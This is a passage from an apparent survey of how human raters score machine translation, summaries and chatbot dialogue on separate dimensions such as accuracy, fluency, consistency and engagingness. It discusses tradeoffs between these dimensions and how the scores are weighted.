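In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) argue that real translations behave like the ones in the table. They used human judgments of two collections. The larger has 11,219 source segments from the 2020 to 2023 WMT test sets, with about ten different machine translations of each. The other has 1,079 segments from a corpus of translations by Russian learners, also with about ten translations of each. They dropped duplicate translations and any segment with fewer than four different versions.

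Nobody had rated accuracy and fluency directly, so the scores come from error marks. For the WMT data, Lim and colleagues counted MQM's accuracy and terminology errors against accuracy, and its fluency, style and locale errors against fluency. They weighted the errors in the usual way and subtracted each total from 25. A translation with one major mistranslation (5 points) and two slightly awkward phrases (1 point each) would score 20 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

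One of the source sentences was "I issued you a refund of the book." These are three of its German translations:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first translation uses the ordinary verb for "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The third uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that German speakers mostly keep for formal writing. None of the eight different translations scored 25 on both accuracy and fluency, and the correlation between the two scores is about −0.76.

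Accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated in most segments in both collections. To test whether this was due to chance, Lim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the translations of each segment, and the real correlations were clearly lower than the shuffled ones. When they pooled all the WMT translations, the correlation was positive, at 0.392.

The learner corpus fits less neatly. Its pooled correlation was slightly negative, at −0.085. Lim and colleagues still count this as Simpson's paradox, since a negative relationship within segments nearly vanishes in the pooled data. That satisfies the definition, but they set out to explain why accuracy and fluency look positively correlated, and in this corpus they don't. They suggest this is due to a ceiling effect. About 71% of the learners' translations had the top score for accuracy and 64% for fluency, so the scores had little room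 to vary. But the figures for the WMT data were 58% and 56%, which are not hugely different. The learners' texts may also have varied less in difficulty, which would weaken the upward effect that a mix of hard and easy sentences has on the pooled correlation.

The scoring method may exaggerate the conflict within segments. An MQM rater gives each error one category, so a phrase that is both clumsy and slightly wrong has to count as one or the other. Suppose three translations differ only in how they handle one tricky phrase. The rater marks a minor accuracy error in the first, a minor fluency error in the second and nothing in the third. The (accuracy, fluency) scores are then (24, 25), (25, 24) and (25, 25), and their correlation is −0.5, although the third translation sacrifices neither accuracy nor fluency. Comparing the results with shuffled scores doesn't correct for this.

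Lim and colleagues also measured accuracy and fluency without error labels. They used a translation model to estimate the probability of the source given the translation, as a proxy for accuracy, and the probability of the translation as text, as a proxy for fluency. The correlations within segments were again mostly negative, including in a third collection of 399 segments translated by humans, but the pooled correlations were between 0.63 and 0.69.

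Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this conflict. If x is the source and y a translation, then p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x|y) measures accuracy and p(y) measures fluency. A competent translator considers only good candidates, and if these all have about the same p(y|x), the product p(x|y) p(y) must also be about the same for all of them. One factor can then rise only if the other falls, so the model's scores conflict partly because of how the two measures are defined. The segments where the model's scores conflicted most were also no more likely than others to have a sharp conflict in the human scores (the correlations were 0.003 and 0.022). The conflict within segments is probably real, but these data are not enough to determine how strong it is or which sentences cause it.

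Simpson's paradox also can't fully explain the 2007 correlations, which compared averages for whole systems. Every system in that campaign translated the same texts, so a hard sentence lowered all their averages. Suppose three systems had produced the table of invented scores, one always translating literally, one always freely and one in between. Their averages for accuracy and fluency would be (7, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), a perfect negative correlation. The two averages can rise together across systems only if some systems are better than others at both.

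### The argument that no system can be perfect at both

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when translation systems can improve accuracy and fluency together. The researchers adapted it from a 2018 result about reconstructing images.

They first define accuracy as closeness to a reference translation, the source, or both. An evaluator chooses how to measure distance, and a system's accuracy is the negative of its average distance, so higher is better. Nearly all the common automatic metrics measure accuracy under this definition. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference, while COMET is a neural network trained to predict human scores. COMET also rewards fluent text, but it still compares the translation with another text.

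Naturalness, by contrast, is a property of a system's output as a whole. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell its output from text by native writers when all of its output is mixed with theirs. Let Q be the distribution of the system's output, R the distribution of native text, and D a measure of the distance between them that is zero only when they are identical. Naturalness is −D(Q, R), so a perfectly natural system scores 0 and every other system scores below 0.

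If a system ignored its input and printed random sentences by native speakers, its output would be perfectly natural but useless as translation. A perfectly accurate system would be perfectly natural only if the distribution of its output happened to equal the distribution of text by native speakers, which Flamich and colleagues argue would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which every natural translation adds something that the source left open. The English phrase "my teacher" doesn't indicate the teacher's sex, but a translator working into German normally has to choose between "Lehrer"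 and "Lehrerin". The neutral "Lehrkraft" avoids the choice but sounds official.

To describe the conflict in general, Flamich and colleagues define a function A(N), the highest accuracy that any possible system could reach while having a naturalness of at least N:

A(N) = max accuracy(Q), subject to −D(Q, R) ≥ N

A(N) can't rise as N rises, because a stricter requirement can only remove systems from the set being compared. Similarly, the tallest left-handed person in a town can't be taller than the tallest person there.

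The curve is also concave if D is convex in Q, as many common distances are. This means that each further step of the same size towards native text lowers the best possible accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 90 at a naturalness of −4 and 80 at −2, and that two systems reach these points. A third system that chooses between them by coin toss for each sentence would have an accuracy of 85. Its output would be an even mixture of theirs, and a mixture's distance from native text is at most the average of the two distances, so its naturalness would be at least −3. The best possible accuracy at −3 is therefore at least 85. If it is 88, accuracy falls by 2 points between −4 and −3 and by 8 points between −3 and −2.

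### How far the argument reaches

The proof shows only that the curve never rises. It could stay flat for a long way, and there a system could become more natural without losing accuracy. A separate claim, that the most accurate system isn't perfectly natural, implies that the curve falls somewhere. Flamich and colleagues say that accuracy and naturalness must move in opposite directions close to the curve, but this is too strong wherever the curve is flat. The proof also doesn't show how steep the fall is. Flamich and colleagues expect the conflict to be mild between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan, and sharper between German and Japanese.

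The definition of naturalness doesn't apply to single sentences. An English speaker might occasionally write "My female teacher is nice", but it is unnatural for a system to write "female teacher" every time the German has "Lehrerin". A critic would need to see a lot of output to notice. Human fluency scores can miss this kind of fault. If a system kept using the same few stock phrases, raters could give every sentence full marks even though the output as a whole looked nothing like native writing. Flamich and colleagues show that averaging raters' fluency scores roughly estimates a distance from native text, but only if native text would always get a perfect score. It probably wouldn't, because raters who look for errors would probably find some in native text too.

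For the argument to hold, Flamich and colleagues also require that R not depend on the translation data. Otherwise, an evaluator could remove the conflict between accuracy and fluency by defining natural English as whatever the most accurate system produces. Natural English would also be defined differently for translations from German and from Japanese, which they call absurd.

That seems right for grammar and style but less so for subject matter. Good English translations of German news would mention Berlin and the Bundestag far more often than native English news does, so a critic could recognise them by topic alone. By this definition, even an excellent human translator's work would be unnatural. Flamich and colleagues let the evaluator choose an R that suits the domain, which helps. But the more closely R matches the topics of the source texts, the less independent it is of the translation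 data.

They also prove a related result for evaluators who take human translations as the standard. It applies whenever a source text can be translated in more than one way. Even if the top-scoring system reproduces the overall mix of human translations for one set of source texts, it will fail to do so for some slightly different set. To succeed on every set, it would have to reproduce the variety of human translations for each source text. But if several translations tie for the best score, a system that always picks the same one scores as well as a system that varies its choice.

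The conflict matters only for systems near the curve. A system far below it can become more accurate and more natural at once, for instance by no longer garbling sentences. This would explain why accuracy and fluency rose together across the 2007 systems, which had plenty of room to improve on both. It would also explain why optimising a system for a metric such as BLEU at first makes its output more natural, but makes it less natural if taken too far.

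### The test on the 2024 systems

Nobody can compute the real curve, because that would require searching every possible translation system. Flamich and colleagues approximated it for WMT's 2024 English-to-German test set. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 candidate translations of each source segment. They scored the candidates for accuracy with chrF or COMET, and for naturalness by the probability that the language model Gemma 2 assigned to the text. They used 20,000 entries from a news collection as a sample of native German. They then combined the two scores, varying the weight on naturalness from 0.0001 to 10,000, and picked the best candidate for each segment at each weight.

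The selection method guarantees that the resulting curve falls and bends as the theory predicts, whether or not the theory is correct. Raising the weight on naturalness can't make the selection less natural or more accurate on average, and points chosen this way always lie on a concave curve. The experiment does show that the candidates with the best accuracy scores weren't always the most natural, since otherwise the curve would have shrunk to a single point. It also understates the conflict, as Flamich and colleagues acknowledge, because picking the best candidate for each segment using known scores gives a better result than a real system could achieve. All the WMT systems fell below the curve.

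Flamich and colleagues also plotted the systems' MQM scores for accuracy and fluency in three language pairs. Among the weaker systems, higher accuracy went with higher fluency. Among the best, it went with lower fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The strongest single example is a system from the company Unbabel, whose accuracy was high but whose fluency suffered. It had the best automatic scores but not the best human ones, and Flamich and colleagues conclude that its developers had optimised it for COMET.

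The pattern among the best systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Flamich and colleagues highlight the systems that no rival beats on both scores. Even random scores would produce this pattern, because a highlighted system that is more accurate than another must be less fluent, or it would beat the other on both.

Correlations across all the systems are a fairer check. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) reports them for eleven sets of MQM data from 2021 to 2024, and all are positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.81 with a median of 0.57. For the three language pairs that Flamich and colleagues plotted, they are 0.72 (English to German), 0.55 (English to Spanish) and 0.57 (Japanese to Chinese). This is consistent with the theory, since a few weak systems can produce a positive correlation even if accuracy and fluency conflict in the best ones. But if systems had been approaching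 the limit, the correlations should have fallen over the years. For English to German, the correlation was 0.64 in 2021 and 0.72 in 2024. Each figure is based on only 12 to 16 systems, so a small change wouldn't show.

Even when accuracy and fluency are positively correlated, they can rank many pairs of systems differently. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) checked whether accuracy and fluency gave the same order for every pair of systems in five WMT test sets. When the orders differed, the researchers checked which one matched the order given by the total MQM score.

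| Test set | Pairs in opposite order | Total score sides with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English–German 2023 | 17 of 66 (26%) | 94% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 35 of 105 (33%) | 91% |
| English–German 2024 | 38 of 136 (28%) | 55% |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 23 of 78 (29%) | 87% |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 20 of 78 (26%) | 100% |

For Japanese to Chinese, the total gave the same ranking as accuracy alone. For English to German in 2024, when accuracy and fluency disagreed, the total matched fluency almost half the time. Some of the disagreements probably come from differences so small that a slightly larger test set would have reversed them, so the percentages in the middle column likely overstate the real conflict.

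### The case for one score

Flamich and colleagues want researchers to compare systems on an accuracy-naturalness plane, a chart with accuracy on one axis and naturalness on the other. Often, few of these comparisons require weighing one quality against the other. Among the four best English-to-German systems of 2020, for example, only eTranslation's beat Tohoku's on accuracy or naturalness.

Someone who accepts the theory can still defend a single score that weights accuracy and fluency to suit a purpose. Flamich and colleagues note that legal and scientific texts need accuracy, while literary translation may gain from more natural flow. Their proof shows that one number can't describe a system completely, but a buyer with a fixed purpose doesn't need a complete description. In about 70% of the pairs that Shayegh and colleagues examined, accuracy and fluency agreed, so any sensible weighting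 would have given the same order.

Separate scores would also require more work from ESA's raters. As a compromise, Lim and colleagues suggest that raters give two quick scores, one for accuracy and one for fluency, as in WMT's 2016 trial.

The defence is weaker when nobody has chosen the weights with a purpose in mind. MQM adds accuracy and fluency penalties together, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Shayegh and Kazemi measure this as accuracy's share of the two variances:

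β = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

For English to German in 2021, the variances were 0.036 for accuracy and 0.124 for fluency, so β, accuracy's share of their sum, was 0.23. In 2024 the variances were 0.448 and 0.125, and β was 0.78. Fluency therefore had more influence on the ranking in 2021 and accuracy had more in 2024, although the weights for major and minor errors hadn't changed. In the Japanese to Chinese data, β was above 0.99.

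This is fine if the aim is to choose among those particular systems. When they are about equally accurate, the choice should depend on fluency. It becomes a problem when researchers use the ranking for something else. WMT, for example, also uses MQM totals to decide which automatic metrics are best. A metric does well if its ranking of the systems matches the human ranking. If the systems differ mostly in accuracy, a metric that barely measures fluency can rank highest, and developers may then use it to build new systems.

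Shayegh and colleagues tested whether this affects the results by building artificial systems from real translations. The first system contained the most accurate available translation of each segment, the second contained the next most accurate, and so on. They built another set in the same way using fluency. On the real systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL ordered the largest share of pairs correctly among the 13 metrics they compared, and their own version of MetricX came seventh. On the artificial systems, CometKiwi fell to seventh and MetricX rose to third.

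Shayegh and Kazemi object that these artificial systems are unrealistic, since sorting translations by quality makes each system far more consistent than a real one. They instead keep the real systems and weight them unequally so that β reaches a chosen value. For Chinese to English in 2023, changing β reordered the metrics repeatedly, while for English to German in 2024 it made little difference. Even with β fixed, removing a single system shifted the rankings, so the balance between accuracy and fluency isn't the main reason these rankings are unstable.

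Both ways of correcting the balance also depend on how researchers sort errors into accuracy and fluency, which Shayegh and Kazemi call subjective. For example, Lim and colleagues count terminology errors against accuracy, while Flamich and colleagues count terms that don't suit the context against fluency. The same mistake can therefore lower a system's accuracy score under one scheme and its fluency score under the other.

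Shayegh and Kazemi don't recommend a particular value of β. They suggest that users write a few pairs of translations for their own purpose, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Users can then adjust β until the highest-ranked metrics are the ones that give their preferred translations higher scores.

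## How summaries are judged on several dimensions

Unlike a translator, a summariser has to leave out most of the source. Someone writing a three-sentence summary of an 800-word article about a council decision has to select what matters (the vote and perhaps the cost, but probably not the mayor's joke), condense it, and put it in an order that makes sense to people who haven't read the article. A summary can be well organised but leave out the vote, or contain all the right facts in a confusing order.

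### The DUC questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing summarisation systems in 2001 at the annual Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Research groups ran their systems on the same news articles, and NIST's assessors judged the results. According to *DUC in context*, the assessors judged language and content separately from the start. They measured content by coverage, or how far a system's summary agreed with one that a person had written. The two weren't fully independent, since it is hard to tell what a badly garbled summary covers.

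Two good summaries of the same articles can select different facts, so a system could lose points for coverage just by choosing differently from one human writer. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* describes the measure NIST used instead. Each set of articles came with a question, such as what American tobacco companies had done to expand abroad. Assessors scored a summary's "responsiveness" from 1 to 5, based on how much of its information helped answer the question. NIST told them to disregard the language unless it obscured the information.

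Assessors still seem to have preferred their own selection of facts. They had also written the human summaries, and *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) reports that in 2005 assessors gave their own summaries an average content score of 4.88 and other people's 4.61. The summaries carried no names, but assessors may have recognised their own, so the difference could reflect pride as well as different opinions about what mattered.

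For language, assessors answered five questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | What a good summary does |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Has no ungrammatical sentences or formatting errors that make it hard to read |
| Non-redundancy | Doesn't repeat facts, sentences or full names unnecessarily |
| Referential clarity | Makes clear who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to |
| Focus | Contains only sentences related to the rest of the summary |
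| Structure and coherence | Builds from sentence to sentence into an organised whole |

In 2005 NIST published the six scores separately, which, as Dang notes, let research groups concentrate on the qualities they wanted to improve. None of the scores measures whether a summary is true to its sources, probably because most systems copied whole sentences from the articles and had few opportunities to get facts wrong.

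### What went into the overall score

NIST added an overall score in 2006. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* reports on systems from 34 research groups and a simple baseline. For each of 50 questions, the systems had to write an answer of at most 250 words based on 25 articles. The baseline copied the opening of the most recent article. Assessors first scored the language and content of every summary. They then gave each summary an overall score based on their "gut" reaction, without looking at their earlier scores. Many found it helpful to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

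| System | Structure and coherence | Content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corporation | 3.28 | 3.08 | 2.84 |
| University of Salerno | 3.08 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Microsoft Research | 1.80 | 2.94 | 2.16 |
| Baseline | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

Microsoft's system came third of 35 on content but only 19th overall. Salerno's was 32nd on content but in the top half overall, ahead of Microsoft's by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Readability alone wasn't enough for a high overall rank, however. The baseline had by far the best coherence, since it copied continuous text by a professional journalist, but it came 28th overall.

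Across the automatic systems, content and overall scores correlated at 0.83. In WMT's 2016 trial, accuracy scores for translations correlated with the official ranking at 0.92 or more. Content scores were therefore a worse substitute for overall judgments of summaries than accuracy scores were for translations, at least for these early summarisation systems, many of which produced text that was hard to read.

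Dang also estimated how much each score contributed, by fitting a linear model:

overall = β₁ × grammaticality + … + β₅ × coherence + β₆ × content + error

The model explained 59% of the variation in overall scores. When it was fitted to each assessor separately, content had the largest weight for nine of the ten, but the weights differed widely. One assessor's weights were 0.73 for content and −0.05 for coherence, while another's were 0.20 and 0.53. If summary A scores one point higher than summary B on content, one point lower on coherence, and the same on the other dimensions, the model predicts that the first assessor would score A about 0.8 points higher overall, and the second would score B about 0.3 points higher.

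All ten assessors had the same task, so this is better evidence than comparisons between weather reports and chatbots that people value qualities differently. But the weights are rough estimates. Each assessor judged only about five questions, which no one else judged, and the model explained less than half the variation in either of these two assessors' overall scores.

The correlation between content and language quality depends heavily on which summaries are included. In 2006, Conroy and Dang found a correlation of 0.16 between content and coherence across the automatic systems. When they added the human summarisers, it rose to 0.89, because people did much better than the machines on both.

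In 2007 NIST had no time to collect overall scores, and the correlation between content and coherence across systems rose to 0.49, the same as the correlation between overall scores and coherence the year before. Conroy and Dang suspect that assessors who could no longer give an overall score let the language influence their content scores. The 2007 systems may also have differed more in general quality. From 2008, NIST continued the evaluations at the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). Dang and Owczarzak report in *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (2009) that assessors scored readability, content and overall responsiveness that year for 57 of the 71 sets of summaries that research groups submitted.

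### Rankings on eleven dimensions

Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein (2020), in *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions*, extended the DUC questions to eleven dimensions, including overall quality. They asked 26 trained raters to judge short summaries of web pages on 49 educational topics. Five of the seven systems were new, and the rankings of the best four varied considerably by dimension:

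| Dimension | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th |
| Referential clarity | 6th | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Structure | 2nd | 5th | 1st | 4th |
| Information content | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Overall quality | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

System H1 rejected any sentence too similar to one it had already chosen, which explains why it did well on non-redundancy. It also looked for sentences with phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand". These sentences often depend on the sentence before them, which may be why readers had trouble telling what H1's summaries referred to.

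Some of these differences may be noise. In a second experiment, crowd workers compared pairs of summaries on six of the dimensions. H2 again came first on overall quality and information content, and H1 again came first on non-redundancy, but the top systems on structure, readability and referential clarity were not the same as in the first experiment.

The trained raters agreed more about overall quality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36) than about any of the other ten dimensions (0.15 to 0.33). This is evidence that the breadth of the question is not the main reason people disagree about overall quality. Alpha can be low when nearly every summary gets a high score, as happened with non-redundancy, but agreement on structure was only 0.26 even though its average score was lower, at 3.0.

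As at DUC, overall quality was most closely related to content. Its correlation was 0.76 with information content, 0.66 with both structure and coherence, and only 0.20 with non-redundancy. Mieskes and colleagues didn't ask whether summaries were true to their sources either. All but one of their systems copied sentences, and the exception appeared only in the second experiment.

### SummEval

By then, many other systems were writing their own sentences, so evaluators needed to check facts. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known set of human scores for such systems. They collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail news articles from 16 neural systems published between 2017 and 2019, and from LEAD-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. Three experts, who had each written a paper or thesis on summarisation, and five crowd workers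 scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What a good summary does |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Builds from sentence to sentence into an organised whole |
| Consistency | States only what the article supports |
| Fluency | Contains well-formed individual sentences |
| Relevance | Includes only important information, without redundancy |

The definition of coherence quotes DUC's question, and the definition of fluency adapts DUC's question on grammaticality. Consistency is new. Relevance combines selecting the right content with avoiding repetition, which DUC scored separately.

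The experts' first scores agreed with each other no better than the crowd workers' did (0.41 versus 0.49). In a second round, the experts reconsidered scores that were far from the other experts', and agreement rose to 0.71. Because they could see each other's earlier scores, the higher figure doesn't measure how well three independent experts would agree.

Even then, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence. This fits the earlier prediction that raters would agree more about consistency than about the choice of content. But most summaries scored close to 5 for consistency, so the experts also had less to disagree about.

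Crowd workers and experts rated the same summaries, but their average scores were almost uncorrelated. One summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers' general impression of a summary influenced all four of their scores.

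These are some of the experts' average scores:

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| LEAD-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pegasus (dynamic mix) | 4.09 | 4.85 | 4.79 | 4.27 |
| GPT-2 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| Human reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| Improve-abs | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

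GPT-2's summaries are more coherent than NEUSUM's but score worse on every other dimension. NEUSUM copies sentences from different parts of the article, so they are grammatical and true to the source but may not fit together. GPT-2 writes its own text, which reads more like a single piece but is less reliable. The ranking of LEAD-3 and Pegasus also depends on the dimension, with Pegasus ahead only on relevance, but the gaps are small.

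The human summaries did poorly largely because many were bullet points joined into a paragraph and some contained links to other articles, not because people are bad at summarizing.

Consistency and fluency scores cluster near the top of the scale. Twelve of the 17 systems, counting LEAD-3, average at least 4.8 for consistency. Among those twelve, consistency varies by only 0.17 points and fluency by 0.20, while relevance varies by 0.64 and coherence by 0.98. Averaging the four scores would therefore rank these twelve systems mostly by coherence and relevance.

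High consistency scores partly reflect copying. Systems that copied longer passages from the article tended to score higher on consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation between the length of copied passages and coherence was only 0.16.

### Consistency as a requirement

SummEval scores consistency on the same scale as the other dimensions, but its definition of consistency describes a condition that a summary either meets or fails. Researchers often treat consistency as a requirement that a summary has to meet before its other qualities count.

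People usually read a summary instead of the source. They can see when a summary is clumsy or disorganised, but if it falsely says that the council approved the bridge, they can't tell from the summary that this is wrong. Good writing doesn't compensate for the mistake, and may make it more convincing. Readers can't see what a summary has left out either, but an omission usually leaves them uninformed rather than misinformed. This distinction is less clear when the omission changes the meaning, for instance if a summary says that the council rejected the plan but leaves out that it did so only until it could find the money.

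A strict consistency requirement penalizes a slightly wrong date as heavily as a reversed decision. It also can't be the only test, because a system can meet it by copying. LEAD-3 scores 4.98 for consistency by copying the first three sentences, which may not be the ones a reader needs. Consistency therefore makes more sense as a minimum standard, with relevance and coherence used to choose among the systems that meet it.

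Average scores are a poor way to check such a standard. A system averages 4.9 whether one summary in ten scores 4 or one in forty scores 1, if all the others score 5. A doctor who relies on the summaries would worry much more about the occasional 1. Reporting the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement would be more useful. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier research that found invented facts in up to 30% of generated summaries.

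### Summaries by language models

Large language models have made fluency much less useful for comparing summarisers. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, had three people rate summaries of 100 CNN articles by GPT-3 and two other models:

| Dimension | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
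| Fluency | 4.97 | 4.88 | 4.78 | 0.19 |
| Consistency | 4.73 | 4.65 | 4.47 | 0.26 |
| Coherence | 4.85 | 4.57 | 4.15 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 4.65 | 4.48 | 3.68 | 0.97 |

The models rank in the same order on every dimension, so a single score would have given the same ranking. Separate scores still show that T0's main weakness was selecting content.

Some researchers no longer ask raters about fluency. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had raters compare summaries of government reports only on coherence, consistency and relevance. Others still use all four dimensions, as *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) did in a test of 20 medical summaries. Instructions for automatic judges also use the old definitions. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the prompt for coherence still quotes the DUC question that Dang set out in 2005.

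Newer sets of dimensions divide content more finely. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) uses faithfulness, completeness and conciseness to judge summaries of texts including news, medical literature and meetings. Faithfulness is close to SummEval's consistency. Completeness and conciseness split SummEval's relevance into whether the summary includes the important information and whether it leaves out the unimportant information.

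Suppose an article contains ten key facts. Summary A covers nine of them in twelve sentences, but six of those sentences contain no key fact. Summary B covers five, one in each of its five sentences. If completeness is the share of key facts covered and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain one, A scores 90% for completeness and 50% for conciseness, while B scores 50% and 100%. A rater asked only about relevance might give both the same score, even though an investor checking for anything important would want A and someone reading on a phone might want B. There was some sign of this conflict in the 2006 DUC results, where Conroy and Dang found a correlation of −0.38 between content and non-redundancy across systems, largely because several systems with poor content, including the baseline, repeated very little.

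Raters still score recent models differently from human writers on some dimensions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people scored summaries by humans and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six summaries by overall quality. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence.

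The researchers offer this as a reason earlier comparisons based on overall preference often found language models about as good as people. A reader who likes the smoother text may not notice that it is less informative or less faithful. That is plausible, though some readers may simply care more about coherence, as the DUC assessor with a weight of 0.53 apparently did. The human advantage on informativeness and faithfulness also depends on who wrote the summaries. It grew on every dataset when the researchers used newly written ones, which the models couldn't have seen in training.

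## How dialogue is judged on several dimensions

Many replies to the same message can be acceptable, so raters need further dimensions, such as interest, warmth or humour, to tell a good chatbot from a dull one. Participants in *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) valued mutual understanding, trust, attentive listening and humour, but how much each mattered depended on the conversation's purpose and who the other person was.

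Raters can also judge either a single reply or a whole conversation. "Do you have any pets?" is a reasonable question on its own, but not if it has already been asked twice in the same conversation. Researchers call each message a turn, so they call the two kinds of score turn-level and conversation-level.

The judge may be the person who had the conversation or an onlooker who reads the transcript. Participants know what they meant and whether they enjoyed the conversation, but each conversation has only one participant to judge it, so researchers can't measure agreement between judges. Several onlookers can judge the same transcript, though they may miss things that annoyed the participant.

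### Engaging but not human

Another paper called *What makes a good conversation?*, by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), tested which properties of a chatbot's replies affect people's opinions of it. The study compared 28 versions of a chatbot that differed in how much it repeated itself, how rare its words were (the measure of specificity), how often it asked questions, and how closely its replies matched the user's last message. More than 100 crowd workers tried each version. Each worker played an assigned character, chatted for six turns and answered eight questions.

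Two of the questions concerned overall quality. For engagingness, workers reported how much they had enjoyed the conversation, and for humanness, whether they thought they had been talking to a bot or a person. The other six covered repetition, interestingness, making sense, fluency, listening and inquisitiveness. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, after an adjustment for harsh and lenient raters:

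| Version | Engagingness | Humanness | Interestingness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 2.29 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 3.35 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 | 2.84 | 3.58 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 3.54 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 | 2.92 | 3.47 |
| Human | 3.04 | 3.35 | 2.92 | 3.68 |

The version that asked more questions was almost as engaging as a person, but it scored a point lower than a person on humanness. Reducing repetition accounted for most of the improvement on both. Asking more questions then raised engagingness by 0.17, which is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and did not raise humanness. Matching replies more closely to the user's last message didn't help.

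The near-tie on engagingness may be due as much to the task as to the chatbot. Even human partners scored only 3.04, perhaps because chatting to a stranger in an assigned character isn't much fun. See and colleagues suspect that workers' interestingness scores partly reflected the task, and the same could be true of engagingness.

Inquisitiveness is a feature dimension, so more isn't always better. On See and colleagues' scale, 3 was ideal and 4 meant that the chatbot asked too many questions. The version that asked a question in 99.5% of its replies had the highest inquisitiveness score but was less engaging than the version that did so in 66%. Averaging inquisitiveness with the other scores would therefore reward a chatbot for asking too many questions.

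### Good replies and good conversations

Mehri and Eskenazi published two sets of human ratings in 2020, mainly for testing automatic metrics. For the first, described in *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), six dialogue researchers rated single replies. The replies continued 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, in which speakers discuss supplied facts, and 60 from PersonaChat, in which they play assigned characters. Three of the researchers rated each reply, and this is the average rank correlation between pairs of them:

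| Dimension | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses the supplied fact | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Agreement was high on whether a reply used the supplied fact, which raters could check, and on overall quality. It was lowest on whether PersonaChat replies were understandable, but nearly all of them were, so there were few differences between replies for raters to agree on.

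When a model predicted overall quality from the other five scores, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual overall scores. Mehri and Eskenazi take this as evidence that the five dimensions cover nearly everything that matters. But the overall question began "Given your answers above", so the raters may have based their overall scores on the other five because the question told them to. The weights also differed between raters, with one putting most emphasis on naturalness and another caring more about whether the reply used the fact.

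The second set, FED, comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020). Crowd workers read 124 conversations in which a person talked to Google's chatbot Meena, to an older chatbot called Mitsuku, or to another person. Five workers judged three replies from each conversation on eight qualities, then the whole conversation on ten others. They also gave overall scores at both levels. Mehri and Eskenazi estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall score:

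| Single replies | Contribution | Whole conversations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 18.1% | Likeable | 12.0% |
| Interesting | 16.2% | Understands the user | 11.0% |
| Fluent | 14.3% | Coherent | 11.0% |
| Correct | 13.8% | Discusses topics in depth | 10.5% |
| Understandable | 10.7% | Flexible | 10.3% |
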